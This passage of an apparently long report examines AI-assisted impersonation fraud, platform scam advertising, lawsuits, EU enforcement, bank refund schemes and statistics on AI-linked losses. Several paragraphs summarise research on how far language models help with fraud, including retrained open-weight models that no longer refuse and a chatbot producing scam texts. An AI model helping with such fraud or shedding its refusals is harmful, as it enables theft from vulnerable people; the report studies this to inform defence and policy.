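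*Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a more direct test. Between December 2025 and March 2026, BEUC and 13 other consumer groups reported 893 advertisements they considered fraudulent to the platforms. Google removed 60% of those it received. TikTok removed 21% and said another 37% were gone before it could review them. Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports. These figures don't allow a clean ranking, because they measure different outcomes and the platforms may have received different kinds of advertisements. Still, each platform often left an advertisement up after a consumer organisation had specifically reported it.

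Google replied that it blocks over 99% of violating advertisements before they run, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. Google's claim and BEUC's findings can both be true, because BEUC could only report advertisements that had got through. Google blocked or removed more than 1.6 billion advertisements in the European Union in a year. If those were 99% of violating advertisements, about 16 million others would have reached the public.

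Removal totals are weak evidence of which platform is safer. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam advertisements in 2024 and suspended 700,000 advertisers for impersonating public figures. Meta removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. Google may be better at finding them, or may receive more. According to Platformer, no platform publishes how common scams are on its service. This makes X and Telegram especially hard to judge, because the consumer groups did not test them. Horwitz reports that resellers of Meta's advertising accounts preferred to do business on encrypted services, including Telegram. Better checks on advertisements on those services would not have affected the resellers' conversations.

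### Lawsuits and the European investigation

The Reuters articles set off a series of lawsuits against Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and California's Santa Clara County in May. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that in October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams. The state's examples include advertisements that impersonated a senior Bank of America executive to draw people into fraudulent share trading on WhatsApp. The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the advertisements and a court-appointed monitor.

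Much of the argument in the American cases is about who made the advertisements. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so plaintiffs have an incentive to show that Meta contributed something of its own. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three victims of cryptocurrency scams allege that Meta helped to create, place and target the advertisements. Rhode Island similarly points to Meta's AI advertising tools. The variants that Meta's software offered Horwitz make the allegation at least plausible. A tool that makes advertising cheaper for honest businesses could therefore make it harder for the platform to argue that it merely carried someone else's message.

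MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the federation denies Section 230 gives Meta "sweeping immunity". In another case, MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports that users told an appeals court Meta can keep scammers away. Meta answers, in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), that it never promised in its terms of service to perform the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but nobody was asking for zero, and Meta's choice in China was between 9% and 19%.

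People whose identities scammers have used are struggling in court too. Two financial professionals sued Meta over advertisements that impersonated them to promote shares that scammers planned to sell once the price rose. In August 2026, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing the case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. Victims continue to sue. In November, Sean Evans brought a class action over advertisements for cryptocurrency investments and for fake services that promise to recover money lost in those investments (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*).

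European regulators have a more direct route, because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to do so. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of scam advertisements that had appeared billions of times in the European Union. It specifically criticises Meta for not properly assessing the use of AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. It suggests remedies including advertiser verification, easier reporting of large numbers of advertisements, and sharing warnings with banks.

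Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to its removals and its use of verification, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The consumer organisation BEUC asked the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google as well, in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026). Britain was further behind. Which? complained in May that the communications regulator, Ofcom, had not yet put its rules on fraudulent advertising in place.

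If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be over $12 billion on the company's 2025 revenue. The Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments, and spread over those four years, the maximum fine would be about $3 billion a year. That is less than half of what Meta was earning worldwide from "higher risk" scam advertisements, though it may exceed what those advertisements brought in from the European Union alone. Taiwan's much smaller fine applied to each advertisement, so Meta could tell in advance that missing one more would cost it far more than the advertisement earned.

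## AI companies, phone networks, banks and the law as guardians

Most impersonation frauds also depend on companies other than a social media platform. An AI company may supply the words or the voice, a phone company may carry the call, and banks usually handle the payment, so each sees only part of the fraud.

| Guardian | What it can see | Main cost of acting | How offenders get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
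| AI company | Requests to its own model | Refusing honest users | A downloadable model |
| Voice-cloning company | The customer and the voice sample | A consent check for each new voice | A service without checks |
| Phone company | The number and route of a call | Blocking genuine calls | An internet messaging app |
| Victim's bank | The payment and the customer's history | Delaying honest payments | A victim who insists on paying |
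| Receiving bank | Money arriving from strangers | Freezing honest accounts | A new account |

### What AI companies can refuse

An AI company can train its models to refuse fraudulent requests and can ban accounts that keep making them. To do either, it must recognise fraud from the text it sees, which is hard because a warm message to a lonely person looks the same whether or not the sender is honest. A company that refused to help with such messages would turn away novelists, language learners and people writing love letters.

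In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much 14 language models would help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They wrote sets of 12 questions that followed a crime from planning to expansion. Another model graded each answer from 1, a refusal, to 6, a tool that needs almost no human direction. Of 20,088 answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which an offender could use the material immediately.

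These figures probably overstate how well refusals work. Half the sets of questions openly stated a criminal purpose, and the models gave more help when the questions came with an innocent explanation. The test also concerned advice and materials for planning a fraud, whereas an experienced offender mainly needs someone to write to the victims. The models seldom refused that kind of work in Squire's simulated furniture sales. In *Scamplified*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2025) got a chatbot to write 100 personalised text messages asking for an urgent transfer of bitcoin.

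Refusals also work only while a company controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run it on their own computer and retrain it not to refuse. Mai and colleagues included two models altered this way, and 22.5% of these models' answers scored 4 or more. One of them, though very small, gave the most usable material of all 14 models when the questions sounded innocent. No company sees the conversations with such a model, so none can ban the user. Safeguards on commercial models may therefore affect the quality of the model an offender uses more than whether the offender has one.

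Bans can work better than refusals against someone who makes hundreds of similar requests, because the pattern may reveal a fraud that no single message would. Mai and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Anthropic and OpenAI of offenders using the companies' models to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing campaigns. These reports cover only the misuse the companies noticed, so they are better evidence of what offenders try than of how many the bans stop. A banned offender can also open another account or switch to another company's model.

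### Consent checks for cloned voices

A voice-cloning company has an easier task, because it can ask for proof that the person being copied agrees. For example, it can ask that person to read out a randomly chosen sentence, then compare the recording with the voice sample. An honest customer could do this in a minute, but an offender with only a minister's old interviews would struggle to produce the new sentence.

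Winters reports that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found in 2025 that major voice-cloning services lacked adequate safeguards against misuse. Most services neither verify the customer's identity nor obtain consent from the person whose voice is copied. Low prices may partly explain the lack of identity checks. Subscriptions start at about $5 a month, so a check at $20, the price one verification company quoted Meta, would use up four months' revenue from a customer on the cheapest plan. Cost hardly justifies omitting the consent check, however, because software can compare two recordings for far less.

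Even if every commercial service checked consent, offenders could still run cloning software themselves. Having to do so would probably deter a beginner more than a gang like the one that robbed Fideuram, which was willing to forge a power of attorney and a law firm's letterhead.

### What phone companies can block

A phone company can see which number a call claims to come from and how the call entered its network. In caller authentication, the caller's phone company adds a digital signature to confirm that the caller is entitled to use the number, and the recipient's phone company checks it. This could have exposed the calls in Guido Crosetto's name that appeared to come from his staff's numbers. But the signature confirms only the right to use the number, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can pass the check and then imitate anyone's voice.

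Phone companies can also block calls and texts. Stimson Center's *Countering Digital Deception* (2025) reports that Australia requires them to filter scam texts and to block calls from abroad that display a false Australian number. Australian phone companies blocked about 456 million scam calls and 414 million scam texts in 2024, or roughly 17 calls and 15 texts per resident. Like the platforms' removal totals, these numbers don't show how many got through. The companies also have to let through calls home from Australians travelling abroad, which display a genuine Australian number.

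Offenders can avoid these controls by using an internet messaging app, as they did at Fideuram. But ordinary calls and texts still lead to large losses. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites British figures in which frauds that began with a call or text made up 12% of cases but 31% of the money lost, while those that began on online platforms made up 69% of cases and 30% of the money. The average fraud that began with a call or text therefore cost about six times as much as one that began on a platform.

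### Machines that answer the scammer

Scam-baiting, or wasting fraudsters' time with false leads, hurts them less when they use a machine to hold the conversation. In a newer form, a language model poses as a willing victim until the offender names the bank account where the money would go. The bank can then close the account, which often belongs to a "mule", someone who passes on stolen money, sometimes without knowing it.

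Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, evaluated a system that, over five months, wrote to 2,638 email addresses used by scammers. Just under half replied, and about 32% of those conversations got payment details from the scammer, so roughly one approach in six succeeded. The conversations averaged ten days and 13 messages, which would be a lot of work for volunteers. A person still reviewed every message before the system sent it.

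*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between automated baiters and an automated scammer that tries to tell them from real victims. Under its assumptions, scamming stops being profitable only when about 58% of the targets a scammer talks to are baiters. Even a large volunteer project would struggle to reach that share against scammers who can contact millions of people.

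The model also separates two effects of automation, cheaper conversations and wider reach. If each conversation costs the scammer one-eighth as much, average earnings per conversation rise from 29.3 to 40.1 units. But the scammer also spends longer talking to baiters and gives away more accounts. A stock of 50 accounts then lasts for 543 conversations instead of 758, so total earnings before the accounts run out hardly change. If the scammer instead reaches eight times as many people and the number of baiters stays the same, each conversation earns almost twice as much and the accounts last for almost four times as many conversations, so total earnings rise about sevenfold.

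Cheap conversation therefore weakens baiting much less than cheap access to more victims does. This result assumes that scammers can't replace a closed account during a campaign, but the underground payment services in "Scam Empire" did so routinely. When scammers can replace accounts, baiting hurts them only if banks close accounts faster than scammers can cheaply obtain new ones.

### What banks can see and stop

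The victim's bank can compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour, and the receiving bank can notice an account that suddenly collects money from strangers. Either can hold a suspicious payment while someone investigates. A payee check, called Confirmation of Payee in Britain, compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. It can alert someone who thinks they are paying a charity but has been given a stranger's account number. It is less useful if the impostor has explained the different name in advance, or if the account belongs to a front company with a convincing name.

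Delays catch a broader range of frauds but also affect more honest people. Frontier Economics estimates that scams recently took £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant bank transfers. If a bank delayed 1% of payments by value and that 1% included half the fraud, it would hold £10,000 of every £1 million sent to stop £58 of fraud, or about £171 of legitimate payments for each pound of fraud. That might justify a phone call to the customer, but not refusing the payment.

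### Britain's compulsory refunds

British banks have a direct financial reason to use these controls. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most consumers tricked into sending money to a fraudster's account in the UK. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who took too little care, unless vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The scheme excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Before it began, receiving banks generally paid nothing, so they had little financial incentive to look for mules.

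The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the scheme's first year. Frontier estimates that the value of these scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The share of all losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. In early 2026, banks refunded 89% of the losses that qualified under the scheme, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

It is harder to tell how much of the fall the scheme caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier relies partly on differences between banks and other payment firms. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%. The scheme would be expected to produce this pattern, since the worst firms had the most to lose under it. But firms with unusually high rates in one period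 often move closer to the average in the next anyway. The firms also said the scheme had motivated or accelerated many of their new controls, which is useful additional evidence.

Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Annual losses through international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the scheme. Frontier puts the annual cost of prevention and administration at £44–56 million, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the scheme caused the whole increase in international fraud, and also reduced scams that victims have not yet reported, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still expects a net benefit. Its reason, which is plausible but unmeasured, is that fraud would probably have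 grown without the scheme, partly through AI.

More recent figures look worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. UK Finance, the banking trade association that produced the figures, counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the payment takes place. Victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams, so many of those counted in early 2026 would have begun in the second half of 2024, around the time the scheme started. This delay could explain some of the increase, but that explanation will weaken with each new set of figures.

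Frontier's 21% also covers only scams that victims reported within six months, so it is of little use for measuring long investment and romance frauds in a celebrity's name. Anne, the French woman deceived by the fake Brad Pitt, would not have qualified for a refund on the €800,000 she sent to Turkey even if she had used a British bank.

### Who should bear the loss

The case for making firms pay has a simple form:

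1. Whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it.
2. Platforms and banks can prevent impersonation fraud more cheaply than its victims can.
3. Therefore, platforms and banks should bear the losses.

The principle comes from the economic study of accident law, particularly the work of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Its purpose is to create an incentive, not to assign blame. A bank that will have to pay for a £100 loss has a reason to spend £20 to prevent it. Applying the principle to impersonation fraud raises problems of careless customers, wrongful blocking and split responsibility.

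Refunds could make customers careless, which matters because a customer can sometimes prevent a fraud with one phone call. There is little sign of this in Britain so far. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and rejected 0.5% as false claims by the customer. *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, an announcement by the Payment Systems Regulator, reports no evidence of reckless behaviour. However, banks told Frontier that they found the rule on care hard to apply. Carelessness could also increase as the scheme becomes better known, since only 24% of consumers knew about it in January 2025. Customers do have other reasons to be careful, because a refund can't undo the distress or shame of being defrauded. In a survey cited by Frontier, 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

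A bank that pays for fraud losses but not for the inconvenience its checks cause customers may block too many payments, whereas Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers blocks too little. Frontier found more friction for payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and customers who seemed vulnerable, but no clear fall in the use of Faster Payments. It did not estimate the cost of the inconvenience. The regulator had earlier estimated that friction and delays would cost consumers £6–25 million a year, and the upper figure would cancel most or all of the net benefit in Frontier's main estimate.

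Split responsibility is a more serious difficulty. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports that two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms, which don't contribute to the refunds. Suppose a check costs £60 and would prevent a £100 loss. It is worth making, but a bank that bears half the loss would save only £50, so it has no financial reason to pay for the check. A platform that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to pay even £1.

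One remedy is to make a firm pay for the whole loss if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. A check costing £60 would then make financial sense for whichever firm could carry it out. But deciding what was reasonable can take months, and the victim may have to wait. Britain's automatic refund system pays victims sooner. The two could work together if the bank refunded the victim first and then recovered the money from a platform that had ignored a warning.

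The argument is therefore stronger for making firms pay for failures they could have prevented than for charging banks for every fraud. It could also apply to a voice-cloning company that skipped a cheap consent check. It does not apply when an offender runs a downloaded model at home, because no company can stop that use.

### The rules in December 2026

Under Britain's refund scheme, individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses from January to September 2025, although differences in what they recorded explain part of the gap. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims because it judged the customers careless, while others rejected none for that reason. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to consult formally in December 2026 on changes to the scheme.

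In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already covers fraud on large platforms, and payment law protects customers when someone else makes a payment without their permission. In October 2026, the EU's highest court ruled on a Polish bank customer who had entered her login details on a fake website and lost about €700. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026), a bank must refund such a payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money from the customer later, but it has to prove the negligence. The rule does not protect customers whom a fraudster persuades to send the money themselves.

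A new Payment Services Regulation would cover some of those cases, but it is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the payee checks after 27 months, according to the financial software company Finologee. Most of the rules would therefore take effect in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

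The regulation would entitle customers to a full refund if someone posing as their bank tricked them into paying, provided they told the bank and the police. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* adds that a platform would have to compensate the bank if it knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This is close to the combined remedy, but the refund covers only bank impersonation, so a fan who sent money to a false singer would have no right to one. The regulation would probably do more against false endorsements, because large platforms would be allowed to carry financial advertisements only from firms authorised in the country concerned, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new Payment Services Regulation*.

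Australia places duties on more kinds of business. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, and the duties apply to an industry once the government has designated it. According to the Stimson Center, the framework is for banks, phone companies and digital platforms, including search engines and messaging services, and businesses that break the rules face financial penalties. Victims don't get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from a business that failed in its duties. Because its duties can apply to several industries, the framework is better suited than Britain's scheme to a fraud that several firms could have stopped, though victims may find it harder to get their money back.

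American law gives less protection to people who were tricked into making a payment themselves. Satyam and colleagues cite a Senate investigation which found that the three largest of the banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. The Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, a bill introduced in 2024, would have made the sending and receiving banks share these losses, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

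The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, allows the commission to seek penalties and refunds from people who pose as a business or government body, for example by claiming to be a tax official. It does not necessarily cover posing as an individual, such as a singer. In February 2024, the commission had already proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply tools or services they have reason to know will be used for impersonation.

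## How much fraud can be traced to generative models

Lawmakers could more easily design rules that make AI companies, platforms or banks pay for fraud if they knew how much of it generative models cause, but published figures vary widely. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, found that AI contributed to 55% of reported cybercrime in 26 African countries, according to OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026). In the United States, only 2.2% of the complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* mention AI. This 25-fold difference probably has more to do with what each organisation counted than with any greater use of AI by criminals in Africa.

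Suppose a gang approaches a million people a year and defrauds 100 of them. It then starts using a chatbot in every conversation, approaches two million people a year and defrauds 120, ten of whom notice something artificial about the messages. The gang used AI in all 120 frauds, and 20 of them would not have happened without it. A newspaper could accurately report that the gang's AI-enabled frauds rose from zero to 120, although its total rose by only a fifth.

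The 20 additional frauds matter most for the economics, but nobody can identify them because they look the same as the other 100. Researchers can estimate their number only by working out how much fraud there would have been without AI. Most published figures instead count the frauds in which victims noticed AI, or thought they did.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them "AI related", with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. The FBI first used the label in 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

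A complaint can refer to AI even if the offender did not use any. Some frauds offer AI as the product, such as a trading robot that supposedly never loses. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) reports that 17% of cryptocurrency scams with active websites claim to sell AI products. Other victims mention AI because they asked a chatbot whether they had been defrauded. TRM, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, found that references to AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022, but only about 13-fold excluding victims who had used AI to investigate. The 13-fold figure still includes frauds that used AI only as a selling point.

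| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing or spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

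Investment fraud accounts for most of the money. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" calls, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a comparison of predicted and observed harms, finds that voice-clone frauds against families make up a larger share of reported incidents than attacks on companies. It counts incidents rather than dollars, so this is consistent with the FBI's small total. Some of these calls may not involve a clone. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, notes that the suspicion of AI comes from victims who say they heard a loved one screaming or asking for help, but a frightened parent could also mistake a sobbing stranger for their child.

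AI-related complaints involve an average loss of about $39,900, almost twice the $20,300 for all other complaints. Most of this gap arises because investment complaints involve large losses and are unusually likely to mention AI, so it is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Investment complaints average $145,000 when they mention AI and $117,000 when they do not. For all other complaints, the averages are $14,500 and $13,000. The remaining differences are modest, and may arise because people who lose more describe the fraud in more detail and so are more likely to mention AI.

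The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would be the same if offenders had not used AI in the remaining cases. Evidence that victims fail to notice AI has to come from elsewhere, such as the listening experiments or interviews with people who worked for the gangs.

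### Losses by age

Reported losses rise steeply with age.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

This pattern would be expected if older people simply had more to lose. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, supports that explanation. It found that people of different ages were about equally likely to have been scammed in 2025. The survey doesn't show how easily older people are deceived, though, because scammers may approach them more often or they may be more careful.

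AI does not seem to change the pattern of losses by age much. People aged 60 and over reported losing $352 million in complaints that mentioned AI, or 4.5% of their total losses, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. The older group's total losses rose by 59% in a year, an increase much larger than the losses they connected with AI.

### Fewer phishing complaints and larger losses

Phishing might be expected to show the effect of language models early, since writing is most of the work.

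| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Complaints from people aged 60 and over | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |

Loss per complaint rose 18-fold in two years, but it does not measure yield per attempt, because most people who delete a phishing email never tell the FBI. Those who do complain may have lost nothing. If thousands of people stopped reporting emails that had not fooled them, loss per complaint would rise even if offenders earned no more.

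The ages suggest that something like this happened. Complaints from people aged 60 and over rose almost 17-fold, while all other complaints fell by half. Older people had certainly received phishing emails before 2024. Perhaps more people started giving their age, which the FBI does not require, or different kinds of people started to complain. The average loss rose by only 36% among those aged 60 and over, but from $52 to $967 among everyone else.

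A drop in harmless complaints can't explain the $197 million rise in total losses. Part of the rise may be real, particularly between 2024 and 2025, when losses tripled while the number of complaints hardly changed. But the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, and a fraud that starts with a phishing email can often fit another category. Moving complaints worth less than 1% of all reported losses into the phishing category would produce the whole increase. Phishing complaints that mention AI account for only $10.3 million in losses. The figures are therefore compatible with higher yield but weak evidence for it.

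### Asking the victims

The figures also depend on whether anyone asks victims about AI. When Gallup asked victims whether their scam had included AI or a deepfake, 12% said yes, more than five times the share of FBI complaints that mention it. By asking, Gallup reminded people of a possibility they might not have thought to mention in a complaint. Its survey also covered smaller scams than most of those reported to the FBI, and victims could still miss AI or wrongly suspect it.

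Impersonation was more common than noticeable AI. The offender posed as technical support in 19% of the scams, as a bank employee in 15%, and as someone in government, politics or law enforcement in 14%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines its impostor scam category by the false identity rather than the technology, so the category measures something close to impersonation fraud, with or without AI. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) describes government and business impersonation as still growing rapidly in the FBI and FTC data. The FTC received about three million reports of all kinds in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Some people complain to both the FBI and the FTC, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

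Gallup estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the FTC's figure. Only 13% of the scams in the survey were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The $68 billion is much less certain than the number of victims, because a few large losses dominate it. The median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. Each respondent represents roughly 49,000 adults, so before any adjustment for extreme answers, one person who lost $100,000 would add almost $5 billion to the national total. The number of victims is easier to check against other polls. Gallup found that 24% of adults had lost money to a scam at some time, and *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites a separate poll in which about 30% had lost money or personal information.

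Multiplying Gallup's 12% by $68 billion gives $8.2 billion, which is not a reliable figure for the cost of AI fraud. The calculation is valid only if scams with AI cost the same on average as other scams and victims correctly identified which scams used AI. Even then, it would estimate losses in frauds that involved AI, not losses that AI caused. The survey's funders include banks, Meta, and two companies that sell fraud protection, Feedzai and Netcraft. The survey's sampling is far better than a count of volunteers, and Gallup says the findings are its own, but several of the funders benefit from attention to the problem.

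British figures also depend on victims identifying AI as a factor. Such reports rose from 193 to 956 between the financial years 2024–25 and 2025–26, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to the City of London Police. Investment fraud made up the largest part, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of trusted public figures.

The steep rise probably reflects both more deepfakes and more people knowing the word "deepfake". Reported losses are still small compared with those from older forms of the same fraud. Scams featuring Martin Lewis alone cost victims about £10 million a year in 2022 and 2023, roughly the total reported lost to all AI-related fraud in 2025–26. Either AI plays a small part in British fraud, or most victims don't mention it when they report the fraud.

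### What the industry counts

Companies that trace cryptocurrency can follow payments that victims never report. They identify scammers' digital addresses and add up the money sent to them. The totals are uncertain because they depend on which addresses a company has identified. ForkLog reports that Chainalysis, one of the largest such companies, counted $14 billion for 2025 and estimated that the total could eventually exceed $17 billion. TRM's figure for crypto scams that year was $35 billion.

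Estimates for past years also grow as companies identify more addresses. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) revised its figure for all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Chainalysis' estimate of scam income in 2024 rose from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. Scam income in 2025 was therefore 41% higher than the original estimate for 2024 but only 17% higher than the revised one.

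Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports Chainalysis's claim that scams linked to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for other scams. According to Investment Executive, the company looked at known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Measuring income has an advantage over counting complaints, but large gangs can afford more tools and may earn more for other reasons.

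An invented example shows how operations that buy AI tools could earn far more than others even if the tools had no effect on income. Suppose 100 large operations take $5 million each and 900 small ones take $300,000 each. If 60% of the large operations and 5% of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average about $3 million and the others about $510,000. The buyers would earn almost six times as much because more of them are large.

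The comparison could also hide a real effect, because a gang that uses a free chatbot, or pays for one by card, would not appear among the buyers. If nearly all gangs use ordinary chatbots, Chainalysis is comparing buyers of specialised tools with other users of AI. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they bought the tools.

Chainalysis also reported that impersonation scams grew by 1,400% in a year. One of its main examples was a text-message campaign imitating E-ZPass, an American road-toll payment system. An offender can send the same unpaid-toll message to everyone, so a language model would save little work. Other publications nevertheless attributed the whole total to AI. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* connects AI-enabled impersonation with all $14 billion. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*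 (2026), a study of scam reports, attributes over $17 billion to "AI-enabled impersonation scams", although that figure was a projection for every kind of crypto scam.

Chainalysis, like TRM, sells tracing services. This gives both companies a reason to publish large figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Burns Koven (2026) of Chainalysis argued that blockchain intelligence should be "foundational" to understanding fraud.

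Security companies mostly count attempts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres between 2024 and 2025. It treats such figures as a sign of growing exposure, not a count of people who lost money. When attempts are nearly free, they can rise 14-fold while the number of victims barely changes. The paper also tries to estimate the number of victims of deepfake investment fraud, but notes that it is not known exactly how many of the recorded complaints are cases of it.

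### Incidents before and after 2022

None of these sources estimates how much fraud would have happened without AI. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) comes closer. It examined 167 documented cases of AI-enabled fraud worldwide from 2019 to 2025, using a version of routine activity theory adapted to online crime. Cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative tools became widely available, and the victims shifted from companies towards individuals.

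The shift fits the offender's costs, since a voice clone can be cheap enough to be worth making even for a call to a family. The rise in cases also fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that AI increased fraud, because the study includes only frauds that involved AI. The count would have risen even if gangs had replaced every human mimic with a voice clone and defrauded the same number of people.

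Documented cases are also a small and unusual selection. The 167 cases cover seven years, but the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025 alone. Journalists had more reason to look for AI and mention it after ChatGPT became famous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that embarrassment or fear of further harm can discourage people and institutions from reporting such incidents, and that public data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

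The study attributes a reduction in exposure to AI-enabled fraud in China to targeted regulation. That would be an important example of guardianship, but documented cases could also fall because local media reported fewer of them or because offenders turned to victims abroad. It is hard to separate these explanations using only a count of published incidents.

### The weeks around ChatGPT's release

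Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to estimate what would have happened without generative AI. They took reports of cryptocurrency scams from Chainabuse, a public reporting site, for January 2021 to October 2023. They then used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend before an event and checks whether the level or the slope changes afterwards. The event was ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Their model was:

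Weekly reports = *a* + *b* × (weeks since the start) + *c* × (0 before the release, 1 after) + *d* × (weeks since the release)

The term *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in the weekly trend. The estimated jump was 722 additional reports a week (95% confidence interval: 416 to 1,028). The earlier trend would have given about 950 reports a week at release, so the jump was roughly 76%. The trend also steepened by about ten reports a week.

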